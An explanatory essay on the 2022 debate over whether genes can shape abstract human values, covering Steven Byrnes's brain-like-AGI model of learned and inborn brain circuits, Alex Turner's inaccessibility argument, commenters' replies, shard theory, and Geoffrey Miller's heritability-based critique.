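# Does the genome shape values? Turner's inaccessibility argument and Byrnes's reply

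## Early 2022: Byrnes's picture of a learning brain steered by inborn circuits

In 2022, two AI safety researchers debated whether the genome shapes values. People care about their children, their reputation and the money they owe, but a newborn has no concept of any of these. The debate starts from the question of how genes, which do not change after conception, can make a person care about anything in particular if the brain learns its concepts during life.

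Alex Turner concluded in July 2022 that genes cannot directly wire up reactions to abstract thoughts. He built on an account of the brain that Steven Byrnes had published over the preceding months, which already contained its own answer to whether genes could shape such reactions. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* ran to fifteen blog posts between January and May 2022, about the length of a 250-page book. Byrnes wanted to know how anyone could safely use a brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would learn and think on principles similar to the brain's. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series halfway point*, a progress note from March 2022, he told readers not to expect him to explain what human values are, because he did not have an answer.

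Byrnes has kept revising the posts. This section cites the current versions, which date from January 2026 for the second and third posts and March 2025 for the thirteenth. It also gives dates for the main changes after 2022 that his changelogs record.

### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2022) defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its output initially helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network whose connection strengths start as random numbers fits this definition, as does an empty flash drive. For neuroscientists, Byrnes compares learning from scratch to memory, which is valuable but doesn't help an animal that has nothing to recall yet. He regards the cortex, striatum and cerebellum as unusually powerful kinds of memory systems.

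In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2022) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex (with which Byrnes counts the hippocampus and part of the amygdala) and the striatum beneath it account for about 80%, and the cerebellum for another 10%. Byrnes originally put the total at 96%, but lowered it in July 2024, when he stopped counting the pallidum and the thalamus. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes largely specify its circuits, which are at work from birth.

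The newborn brain is still not a blank slate, because genes supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions, and the rates at which different regions learn at different ages. Byrnes would say the cortex learns from scratch even if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, as long as each one started without useful content.

He also denies that the hypothesis favours nurture over nature, and he uses an invented songbird to explain why. Suppose the bird's brainstem contains a standard for what a good song sounds like but no recipe for producing one. The bird tries out sounds, the brainstem signals which attempts come closer, and in time the bird sings well. It has learned to sing from scratch, yet most people would call the song innate, and Byrnes thinks they would be right. In his account of human motivation, an inborn standard similarly trains the brain,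 which learns a skill or desire as a result.

### The evidence for the division

Byrnes, who updated his stated confidence in the hypothesis in January 2026, bases that confidence mostly on how useful the hypothesis has been in his own work. For years he has assumed it while trying to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology. He reasons that such a restrictive assumption would soon have led to a dead end if it were false, and he says he keeps finding good explanations. This evidence is hard for anyone else to weigh, because Byrnes both came up with the explanations and judged them to be good.

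Newborns provide a more direct test, since any useful behaviour that a baby has not learned should come from the brainstem or hypothalamus. Morton and Johnson argued in 1991 that newborn perception and movement are controlled mainly by structures below the cortex. In October 2024 Byrnes added a second reference, a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph find no cortical control of eye, face, head and limb movements at birth. But the test is hard to run. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months an infant has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb.

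The other two arguments come from the brain's structure. Byrnes believes that every region of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, although adult regions handle tasks as different as vision and language. A single learning algorithm could produce that variety from different inputs, much as one type of artificial network can learn to generate text, images or music, but he cannot see how one algorithm could do so without learning. He also points to granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. In fruit flies, the comparable cells are wired differently even in genetically identical animals. If the fine wiring is random, the neurons downstream must learn before they can use its output.

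A commenter below the post thought this went too far for the cortex. When experimenters suture an animal's eyelids shut before it has seen anything, its visual neurons still prefer lines of certain orientations. The commenter argued that edges have been around for as long as eyes have, so evolution should have given the cortex a head start on them. Byrnes replied that random fine wiring would rule out that kind of head start, and that a built-in bias towards certain patterns is in any case compatible with learning from scratch. Another possible answer, given in a footnote to the post, is that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may act as practice data before an animal can see. The commenter eventually granted that a program starting from scratch could learn to do what the cortex does, but still suspected that the real brain takes shortcuts.

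In a survey of opinion that he expanded in January 2026, Byrnes also expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to reject the hypothesis, because they hold that the cortex contains innate specialised modules. He is unsure how far it departs from mainstream neuroscience, where he finds that few people have asked the question.

### Steering and the symbol grounding problem

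Byrnes thinks of the Steering Subsystem as the brain's "business logic", a programming term for code that carries out specific practical requirements, such as attaching a certain form to a tax return from Texas. He added the term to his post in July 2024. One of the subsystem's rules produces goosebumps in the cold. Another, which he locates in a known group of neurons in the hypothalamus, responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, slowing growth, reducing fertility and starting to reward the cortex for getting food.

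That last item is the steering, in which reward signals from the Steering Subsystem train the Learning Subsystem. Animals with different rewards learn to behave differently. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in roughly similar ways, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards gaining status (Byrnes admits he is oversimplifying). An explicit goal such as getting out of debt comes from both subsystems, because inborn drives make some outcomes attractive and learned concepts supply the idea of debt.

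The division between learned and inborn circuits makes it hard for reward circuitry to detect what it is supposed to reward. A dark blob that expands in the upper part of a mouse's visual field often means a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem detector for such blobs that connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex may also learn to represent expanding blobs, but genes cannot use that representation because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will form it, or whether any will. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in a brainstem structure with fixed wiring and once in the cortex.

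For birds of prey a crude detector is good enough. It is much less clear what would do for grades, popularity or an insult. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post, takes the case of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks he is stupid. He attributes the sting to an inborn drive to feel liked and admired. Children crave admiration from a very young age, he observes, even when it gains them nothing. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. The drive also varies between people in the way that sensitivity to pain or hunger does, and some psychopaths apparently lack it. This is casual evidence. Byrnes has firmer support in rodent studies, where groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control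 social behaviours. (In 2022 his running example was envy. He replaced it in July 2024, having come to suspect that envy is ordinary frustrated craving: a child without juice may feel much the same in front of an empty shop shelf as in front of another child's juice box.)

The listener's brain represents Rita's remark as a pattern of firing in its world model, the learned web of concepts it uses to represent its surroundings and predict what will happen. The patterns in this web are unlabeled. Genes cannot have connected this one to the drive, because the listener learned about Rita, politics and veiled insults within one lifetime. To learn the connection, the brain would need a signal that marks right and wrong answers, which leaves the question of what inborn circuit could produce that signal. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, in which the Steering Subsystem has to tie the symbols,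 here the learned concepts, to suitable reactions. He allows that there may be no solution, in which case the idea of learning from scratch would have to be abandoned.

### Thought assessors, geese and strangers

Byrnes's proposed solution depends on what he calls thought assessors. Each is a learned predictor that can draw on any activity in the world model to predict one particular signal in the Steering Subsystem. One assessor predicts a sweet taste, another goosebumps, another a cringe, and Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands. Whenever the prediction differs from the signal that follows, the assessor adjusts its connections. After some experience with candy, the thought of eating a piece is enough to set off the sweet-taste assessor.

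Although genes could not map the assessor's tangled inputs in advance, they do set the path of its output, so inborn circuits can connect to that path as easily as they connect to the eye.

Byrnes first applies the idea to filial imprinting. Goslings imprint on a conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and follow it from then on. The object is usually their mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes posits an assessor for "mother" and a simple image detector in the brainstem. During those three hours, whenever the detector picks up something roughly mother-like, it sends a training signal, and the assessor strengthens its response to whatever the gosling is seeing. The training signals then stop permanently.

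Some invented numbers may help. (They are an illustration, not a measurement of geese.) Let the detector send s = 1 when a large moving thing is near. Let w be the strength of the link between the gosling's learned pattern for "mother" and the assessor. It starts at 0, and each sighting during the critical period changes it by the rule

w ← w + 0.5(s − w)

Each sighting closes half of the remaining gap, so w goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and then learning stops. From then on, the "mother" pattern sends a signal of 0.875 down the line whatever the detector is doing, and that is enough to trigger the reaction. Genes supplied the detector, the learning rule, the timetable and the line, but they didn't have to specify where the pattern for "mother" would form.

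Stopping the learning also matters, because each later sighting of the mother sitting still (s = 0) would otherwise have halved the link, first to about 0.44 and then to about 0.22.

In Byrnes's version, the assessor's output feeds into a reward. The gosling gets this reward for being near the imprinted object and looking at it, and also for planning to get there. So an inborn circuit produces something like a desire for a specific, learned object.

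A commenter pointed out that a frozen link could fail because the gosling goes on learning. If its representation of its mother shifts to other neurons, the old connection will point at the wrong thing. Byrnes conceded that this could happen and doubted that there was a direct fix, because after the critical period nothing independent remains to check the assessor against. An assessor that retrained itself on its own high-confidence outputs might remain accurate, or might drift until it responded to noise. He suggested that an older goose might switch to another mechanism, such as a liking for very familiar geese. He described all this as casual speculation by someone who knows little about geese.

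In his second sketch, of small children's fear of strangers, learning continues. Brainstem circuits detect an adult from sight, sound and smell, and by default this produces fear. Assessors can cancel the default if they predict safety or comfort. When a child first meets a particular adult, the assessors make no strong prediction, the child is scared, and the assessors update. At the second meeting they predict fear, but the adult stays for a while, brings out a toy, and nothing bad happens. The fear subsides, and the assessors update again. At the third meeting they predict relaxed play, which cancels the default fear.

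The inborn rule refers only to adults in general, but the child ends up with a separate attitude to each adult it knows. Byrnes does not insist that children really work this way. One parent replied that their baby was happy with strangers until about four months, well after he seemed able to recognise his parents, and concluded that any inborn window for attachment opens late. Another reader doubted that the fear needs a dedicated circuit, since people are much harder to predict than objects and a child might learn to be wary of them for that reason alone.

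### Transient empathetic simulations

Neither sketch explains the Rita example, because the brainstem can detect an adult but has no crude detector for contempt. Byrnes needs a third mechanism for this, which he first described in an October 2020 talk, *“Little glimpses of empathy” as the foundation for social emotions*. He kept that name in the 2022 post and changed it to "transient empathetic simulation" in July 2024.

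One assessor, for example, predicts a cringe. It has learned to respond to the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched". The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" is different but presumably shares some neurons with the first, so seeing another man get punched should produce a weaker cringe signal on the same inborn line. Byrnes thinks this solves much of the problem of social instincts, because the Steering Subsystem now receives an indication of what somebody else is feeling, in a form that inborn circuits can use.

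An inborn circuit could combine that indication with the person's own current state, how much they like or admire the other person, and a brainstem signal that a human being is in view. It could then output a reward, a further feeling or a training signal for other assessors. For example, a very crude envy circuit would output a negative reward whenever the person is unhappy and the simulation indicates that someone else is happy.

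As that example suggests, the mechanism has little to do with kindness. It would also be involved in schadenfreude and in the extra anger people feel when the person they are shouting at stays calm. Byrnes separates these fast, involuntary echoes from everyday empathy, which takes longer and often some effort. He proposes that in everyday empathy the assessors' prediction is strong and lasting enough to take over the empathiser's own state, so that the other person's pain becomes unpleasant in itself and the empathiser wants it to end or wants to look away.

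Byrnes discusses two remaining difficulties in a footnote. First, a passing cringe may also come from imagining one's own future, and the Steering Subsystem needs some way to tell the cases apart. Second, ordinary learning ought to erase the effect, because each time someone else takes the punch and no blow lands on the observer, the cringe assessor has made a false prediction and should be corrected. His preferred remedy is another assessor, trained with the help of the brainstem's human-detectors to respond when attention is on another person. While it is active, the circuit would withhold the corrections. This could work, but the mechanism would then need additional inborn parts as well as learning from scratch, and in 2022 Byrnes had no experiment that showed those parts exist.

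Byrnes gives three reasons for believing in the mechanism. First, he notices that he feels proudest at the exact moment when he imagines a friend being impressed. Second, such signals should arise by themselves if the rest of his model is right, so evolution would only have needed to add circuits that respond to them. Third, he can think of no other way to build most social instincts within the model. This last reason depends on the model being right, and a reader asked whether dedicated inborn circuitry might do the job instead. Byrnes answered that he could see no such option compatible with learning from scratch, which he had other reasons to believe. But he accepted that if no plausible account of social instincts could fit with learning from scratch, he would have to throw out posts 2 to 7. He returned to the details in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in November 2024.

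## July 2022: Turner's argument and the first replies

Byrnes assumed that evolution had somehow solved the symbol grounding problem and went looking for the solution. On 7 July 2022 Turner published *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, which started from the same problem and argued that nothing in the genes could predict where in the brain an abstract thought will occur. Turner (2022) cites Byrnes's thirteenth post as related work, thanks Byrnes for feedback, and says he would not have had the idea without his discussions with Quintin Pope. *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of the theory that Turner and Pope later developed, describes Turner as a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Pope as a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University.

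### From trees to death

Turner starts by imagining a team that wants to build an AI that cares about trees for their own sake. They expect the AI to learn a world model that includes a fairly human concept of a tree, so they plan to write a rule that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are and scores the situation accordingly. But they must write the rule before training, when the network has no concept of a tree. They can't write the lookup because they don't know which circuits will end up representing trees or how those circuits will encode them. Turner calls this problem information inaccessibility.

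He argues that genes face the same obstacle with a concept like death. He does not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Genes can connect an inborn circuit to a signal if they can predict the signal's neural address, meaning the place in the brain where it occurs.
2. Concepts such as death, family and status belong to a learned world model, which is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out random.
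3. Genes therefore cannot predict the address of such a concept. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
4. Evolution is very unlikely to have found some other way of locating many of these concepts.

Turner concluded that genes probably do not build circuits that detect abstract thoughts and react to them, so human values and biases must come from simpler inborn machinery.

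Turner says in a footnote that he assumes the cortex learns from scratch because the assumption is clean and seems likely, but that values could be inaccessible even without it. His argument depends more on the premise about other ways of locating a concept, which he defends only briefly, in an appendix. Most of the critical replies challenged that premise.

The post lists eleven kinds of detector that Turner thinks genes cannot specify. Some would detect thoughts about one's family, seeking power or cheating on a partner. One would detect that someone else has higher status, and another would detect a scam and make the victim want to punish the scammer. The list also includes biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because they have already spent money or effort on it. Another item is a circuit that would detect when a person's basic picture of the world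 changes, as when a child learns that animals are made of cells, and help the person through the change.

Turner does not object to an inborn detector for cute faces. The retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, are in a predictable place, so genes could specify a circuit that connects to them and releases reward. Byrnes's example of the mouse, which has a brainstem detector for expanding dark blobs, is of the same kind. Turner also accepts that genes set up the brain's overall architecture, its main learning systems and each region's learning settings. He calls this machinery simple only in comparison with an inborn detector for high status, just as the code for a machine learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains.

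### What "directly" means

Turner counts a death detector as directly specified if genes lay down a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and not otherwise. He accepts that genes help to produce the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, but calls this indirect specification, much as a programmer helps to produce everything in a trained network by choosing the training method and the data. Human brains reliably develop cells that respond to edges, for example, but Turner does not count these as directly specified, because a network can learn them simply by getting better at seeing.

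The title of the post makes no such distinction, and one commenter complained that words like "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for such a complex topic. The commenter wrote that one person might consider a method roundabout while another considered it direct specification, and that it was hard to tell whether there was any disagreement. Turner replied that he had wavered over writing "seem inaccessible" instead. He kept the flat statement because it described his belief, though he knew readers might mistake an inference for an established fact.

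In the appendix he sets out a three-way choice, of which at least one option must be true:

- Genes overcame information inaccessibility, and AI designers can overcome it too.
- Genes overcame it by some means that AI designers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events and concepts.

Turner argues that genes cannot access most concepts. One commenter expected that genes had found workable methods for some items on Turner's list but had no access to others.

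### The argument from blindness

Even if a brain's wiring is random at birth, the concepts it learns could still end up in predictable places. Different brains might learn the same concepts in the same order (edges, then shapes, then people) and might put each one in a similar position relative to the last. An inborn circuit could then locate "person" at a fixed distance from "edge".

Turner answers with the case of people born blind. Their brains develop dramatically different functional areas, so he infers that their concept of a person forms in a quite different place relative to its neighbours. A circuit that checked the usual position would miss it. If that circuit were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind would care less about others. Turner assumes they don't, and concludes that the circuit either contributes little or does not exist.

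A commenter who thought that genes could work out a concept's position from its distances to simpler concepts was not persuaded by Turner's counterargument, which Turner called decisive. The commenter replied that neuroscientists know too little about how the brain's physical layout relates to the algorithm it runs, and that the differences in blind people's brains might not affect the concept of a person or whatever process checks for it. This is a fair objection to the word "decisive", because Turner infers the concept's new position from large-scale differences between brains and cites no measurement of the concept itself.

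Even if the inference is right, it rules out only circuits that check a fixed location, whether that location is defined relative to the skull or to other concepts. A process that searches the brain for whatever responds to certain examples would still find the concept wherever it formed. The examples could not all be visual, because they would fail in a person who has never seen anything, but voices, touch and smell might still work. Turner grants that checking a location is only one way to build a detector for thoughts about people.

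He thought there was less than a 4% chance that evolution had built such a detector by any method. After talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he raised his estimate to about 8%, though this figure was for the broader claim that genes access several interesting mental events. He still thought it highly implausible that genes access most such events.

On 29 August 2022 Turner lowered his estimate to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman replied with research by Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and complained that calling a behaviour innate stops people from investigating how it develops. Lehrman's reply is a good reason to distrust casual appeals to instinct, but it is weak evidence about whether genes can locate a concept,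 and the percentages are best read as a record of Turner's confidence. The estimate stayed at 3% until October 2024.

### Finding a concept by example

The most direct challenge to the argument came from a commenter who proposed a mechanism that doesn't need the genome to specify a neuron's address. Suppose genes could encode ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, an inborn process could run through the pictures, find the neuron that responded most strongly, and connect a reaction to it. The commenter used this example to illustrate how genes might pick out a concept by giving constraints it has to satisfy, without defining its exact boundary. The commenter did not believe that genes actually store pictures.

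The examples must include some that show the target without the features that usually accompany it. Suppose the "tree" neuron responds with strength 0.9 to any picture of a tree, and a "green" neuron responds with strength 1 to anything leafy and 0 to bare branches. If all ten pictures show trees in leaf, the responses total 10 for "green" and 9 for "tree", so the reaction attaches to the wrong concept. Replacing two of the pictures with bare winter trees lowers the "green" total to 8, so the reaction attaches to "tree" instead.

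The commenter suggested several constraints on the concept of death: it comes after serious illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and others can no longer do anything once it happens to them. People in many cultures develop a concept that fits these constraints, and small children, who don't have one yet, often endanger themselves without showing fear.

Turner agreed that some possible genome, perhaps an extremely complicated one, could do this. He compared the proposal to ideas in AI alignment that nobody can immediately refute but that fail when someone tries them. After allowing for evolution's many attempts and for clever solutions he had not thought of, he gave such methods a 4 to 8% chance of explaining a significant part of human mental life. He also pointed out that the constraints face the original problem, because an inborn process would first have to locate abstract ideas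 such as "resembles dreamless sleep" and "loses power", which can't enter through the eye as a picture of a tree can.

Another reply used the evidence from children against the proposal. Adults often have to explain to a child that death is bad and that the dead person is not just asleep or far away. If the aversion were inborn, it ought to appear as soon as the child has the concept. People also have an ordinary reason to avoid death, since it would prevent nearly everything else they want. The writer would also hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, even though evolution surely didn't prepare anyone for that.

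The commenter conceded that fear of death might derive from other fears, but still thought some of those could be anchored by example. The commenter also argued that differences between cultures did not matter, because the process would choose the best match in each brain, whether or not that brain's idea of death included ghosts. The commenter expected genes to reach only a few concepts this way, with the rest of human motivation emerging from them. Turner answered that most of what he wanted to infer required only that a relatively small set of inborn circuits produce most values, and that he and the commenter perhaps disagreed less than he had thought.

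### Proxies and imprinting

Another commenter argued that evolution had repeatedly solved the problem through what they called proxy matching. Genes specify a crude detector that tends to be active at the same time as the target learned circuit. During a critical period the two become linked, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. The detector only has to match the right circuit better than it matches the alternatives at that stage, so it can work without capturing the full concept. Byrnes's gosling, in which a simple detector trains a thought assessor for "mother", works in much the same way.

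The commenter extended the idea to human motives. Inborn detectors for faces, body shape and symmetry could be the basis of sexual attraction, while a record of who was most familiar in childhood could suppress it towards relatives. Jealousy might involve two steps. Attraction would first focus attention on a particular person, and then inborn responses to gaze, smiling, laughter and tone of voice would help to identify the thought that this person is attracted to somebody else.

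The commenter offered as evidence the mistakes that crude detectors should produce. Chicks imprint on humans and on gliders. People feel attraction to pictures, relatives who grew up apart can be attracted to each other, and people get angry at inanimate objects. These cases fit the hypothesis, but the commenter chose them with the hypothesis already in mind, and a person who had learned only from reward might make many of the same mistakes.

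Turner liked the comment but did not see how it showed that genes reliably locate learned concepts. The commenter replied that the method is reliable only when the early environment is normal, which is why the mistakes occur.

Turner pressed harder with someone else, who had proposed rough proxies for status and scams. He asked what proxy for "someone is cheating me" could both pick out that concept and explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Every candidate he came up with seemed implausible to him, including a detector for the bodily signs of anger. He did not think people's distinctive bodily reactions to being cheated settled the question, because he would expect them whether or not genes had located the concept.

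The example of imprinting did not persuade Turner or Pope, because imprinting relies on things the animal can sense. Pope described it as simple circuitry that attaches good feelings to certain clusters of visual features early in life. In this account, the animal learns the concept "mother" by itself and comes to value its mother because being near her has felt good, so the inborn circuit never has to find that concept in the world model. Someone also suggested that genes could make a baby's brain store the face it sees most often and link it to reward. Turner and Pope likewise replied that genes could well do that, but that they would probably not be locating the concept of family.

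One commenter described two ways imprinting could work. An inborn detector might only supply reward, leaving the animal to learn its own concepts and desires. Or it might also train a link from the learned concept to other inborn circuits, so that those circuits respond to the concept from then on. The commenter expected both to happen and suspected that Turner and Pope were only considering reward.

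Byrnes's gosling fits the reading of "access" that allows a trained link, since it ends up with an inborn line that responds to the learned "mother" pattern. Turner can still deny that genes specified this detector directly, since they supplied a training procedure and the connection came from experience. Much of the dispute over imprinting is therefore about what counts as access, while the dispute over cheating is about facts, because nobody had named a sensory signal that would train the right link.

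Research on fear gives Turner some support. A commenter reported that evolutionary psychologists used to propose an inborn fear of snakes and spiders, but that newer work suggests a bias in attention. People notice those shapes more readily and so have more chances to learn to fear them. On this account, an inborn effect on the senses leads to a common fear without any circuit that detects thoughts about snakes.

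### Older control systems in the body

Animals managed hunger, danger and mating long before any of them had a cortex, and organisms without neurons do much of this too. One commenter argued that evolution therefore did not need to search a learned world model for goals. It could connect the new learning machinery to the old control systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Kulveit had given a similar account in earlier forum discussions (*All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*), using an idea from the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

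In Friston's theory, the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and acts to reduce its prediction errors. Genes can hold a prediction fixed, such as "I am not hungry". When the body runs short of food, that prediction is wrong, and eating can correct the error. Over time the brain learns which objects and plans lead to food. A lion could acquire meaning in a similar way. The brain recognises a lion, older circuits release chemicals, and the brain senses the resulting change in the body and learns to predict it.

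Turner thought much of this sounded right, and it made him less sure what counts as simple for evolution. Distant ancestors with simpler world models might have evolved a crude food detector that humans inherited. He did not see how bodily signals helped explain love for one's family, but he considered that an easier case anyway, because relatives are usually close enough to see and hear.

A later reviewer made the same objection more forcefully below Turner's post, calling the post influential but confused. The reviewer argued that the cortex learns its concepts partly to predict bodily signals, so these concepts are tied to the old circuits from the start, which gives genes access to many of them. The reviewer invited readers to check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, which sets off an old bodily fear response.

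Turner agreed that he should have said more about the control circuits that existed before the cortex. He also allowed that genes might well have more access than his post supposed. But he asked whether anyone knew that genes had meaningful access to abstract concepts, and said he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence.

The example of the imagined attacker cannot provide that evidence, because it shows only that a thought can trigger an inborn reaction, which Turner never denied. The link between the two could have formed through ordinary learning from frightening experiences, films or warnings, and Byrnes's thought assessors would still produce the same flash of fear. Settling the question would require knowing how the link formed.

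### Measuring what genes fix

Another objection was that "directly specified" has no clear meaning. One commenter argued that if human brains reliably converge on some algorithm, then genes in effect specify it. Turner replied with his distinction between laying down a circuit and setting up a process that learns one. The commenter objected that anything can be said to specify anything else if the code connecting them is free to vary, and proposed asking how far genes and environment each determine the outcome.

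In the commenter's notation, a genome *g* and an environment *e* together produce a brain, *f*(*g*, *e*). A second function, *h*, picks out a property of that brain, such as how strongly its owner fears heights:

property = *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*))

One can then calculate how much information *g* and *e* each carry about the property, or ask whether the property is easier to change by altering the genome or the environment.

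Suppose a gene comes in two equally common versions, and everyone with one version fears heights while nobody with the other does. Knowing a person's version then provides one bit of information about whether they have the fear, and knowing their upbringing provides none. But if every living person had the fear, both figures would be zero because there would be no uncertainty, even if genes caused it entirely. For universal traits, which are most of what Turner wants to explain, the calculation has to include genomes and environments that do not occur in the present population.

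Comparisons between societies come closer to altering the environment. In the 1960s researchers tested people from 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads and tails make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The researchers suggested that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among the square corners of modern buildings. A commenter cited the study in support of Turner, as a case where something that seems innate depends heavily on upbringing, although it concerns perception rather than values.

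None of these measurements would reveal the mechanism. A gene that made praise more rewarding might make its carriers more ambitious without any circuit that detects thoughts about power. One commenter thought the mechanism should not matter, because if a gene's only visible effect were to change how people think about seeking power, then genes would have fine control over that concept, however indirectly. Pope agreed that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power, but said that he and Turner cared a great deal about how genes do this. He wrote that they were not defending an extreme blank-slate view.

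## Autumn 2022: Byrnes's reply and how much the two agree

Pope had said that he and Turner were not defending a blank slate, but people still read them that way. In early September 2022 the two published their main statement of shard theory, which explains human values as products of learning and reward. They described values as heuristics "bootstrapped from crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry" and denied that they are a complicated set of drives written into the genes. Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, thought this gave genes far too small a role. The theory had borrowed Byrnes's picture of the brain, but he disliked the word "crude".

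### How a shard forms

Turner and Pope assume that most of the brain's circuits learn from scratch, and that the brain learns both by predicting its own inputs and from reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, illustrates the theory with a friendship. When a friend smiles, the person's reward circuitry responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. In time the person develops a "friendship-shard", which pushes them towards spending time together whenever the friend is nearby.

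Other shards may push in other directions, and Turner and Pope compare settling on a plan to bidding. Turner has said that shards are not little agents with their own picture of the world. He guessed that most pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

Genes come into this account mainly through reward. One reader asked whether the theory meant that values grow out of a general learning algorithm plus some evolutionary nudges, for example towards friendship and away from disgusting things. One of the two confirmed that it did. They opposed the view that genes settle much of human values in advance and in a complicated way, so that values are closer to adaptations than to things people learn. The one who replied admitted to having read little evolutionary psychology, but expected to find most of it implausible because of the inaccessibility argument.

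### Miller's critique

Miller published a roughly 6,000-word critique on 20 October 2022. He liked the theory's ambition and thought a revised version might survive, but he objected to its assumptions about genes. He also anticipated that people might point to the inborn reward circuits in the theory's defence. No credible blank-slate theory has ever been completely blank, he wrote, and even the most radical behaviourists accepted that sugar is rewarding because people have evolved taste receptors for sweetness. Miller considers a theory a blank slate if it keeps the inborn part to a minimum and leaves the rest to upbringing and culture.

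Miller's main evidence came from behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences between people relate to differences in their behaviour. A 2015 review of twin research on 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49. Another review that year found a heritability of about 0.40 for the main personality traits. Miller argued that these traits contain values, since an extravert finds company more rewarding and an agreeable person cares more about kindness. He also reported that political, religious and moral attitudes were moderately heritable, and that the family people grew up in explained much less than most would expect.

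Miller also argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience did everything afterwards, genetic influence should fade as people grow up. But according to a 2014 review, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. A study of helpful behaviour in children found a rise in heritability between the ages of two and seven. However, a large analysis that Miller also cites found that the heritability of personality falls slightly with age, so the rise is common but not universal.

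He also cited brain imaging studies that find genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, which he took to contradict the assumption that the cortex starts out random.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is a fraction:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

Variance here means how widely people differ on a trait. A heritability of 0.5 means that genetic differences account for half of the variance in a particular group, not that genes determined half of any one person's political views.

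Twin studies estimate the fraction by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Suppose, for illustration, that identical twins correlate at 0.60 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.35. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings and genetic effects add up, the gap of 0.25 reflects the half of the genetic variation that only identical twins share. Doubling it gives a heritability of 0.50. The remaining 0.10 of the identical twins' correlation is attributed to the environment that twins share, and the last 0.40 of the variance to everything else, including measurement error. Byrnes later wrote a long guide to the subject, *Heritability*, which covers this model and its limitations.

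The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against treating a heritability estimate as a biological constant, because it describes a trait in a particular population and the variances depend on the time and place. One of Miller's readers made the related point that researchers usually compare twins within a single culture, so an influence that shifts everybody's values together will not appear in the estimate, however strong it is.

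Researchers also disagree about how heritable traits are. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, a December 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, twin studies put the heritability of most traits at 50% or more, whereas studies that look for the responsible genes have usually found enough to explain only 10 to 20%. Some people think the twin studies overestimate heritability, and others think the remaining genes are hard to find.

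Even an undisputed heritability figure would not show how the genes act. *Beware the phony horserace between genes and environments* discusses genes for skin colour, which can affect mental health in a society that discriminates by skin tone but would have no such effect without the discrimination. A commenter on Miller's critique observed that playing basketball is probably heritable too, largely because height is.

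Turner's example was mathematical ability, which appears to be heritable. He doubted that genes specify circuits for it, because human ancestors had little need for mathematics. He suggested that genes might adjust the learning settings of the regions that usually end up doing mathematics, or how neurons in those regions first connect. He expected similar explanations for heritable biases.

Miller's figures are evidence against the view that genes make no difference to what people value, but they can't show whether a gene works through a detector for abstract thoughts, a stronger reward or a person's height. Pope told Miller that he had not studied behaviour genetics much, but that his rough prior was that genes explain about half the variance in a given trait, including values. That is almost exactly the average in the twin review. He thought shard theory predicts no particular level of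 heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

### Desires and the reward circuits behind them

Byrnes replied at length in a comment under Miller's post. He suspected that shard theory's claims about the brain came largely from his own post on learning from scratch and had been distorted in the retelling. He found the critique odd, because he considers twin studies compelling and often brings them up in conversation. His only complaints about Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate*, which Miller had recommended, concerned chapter 5.

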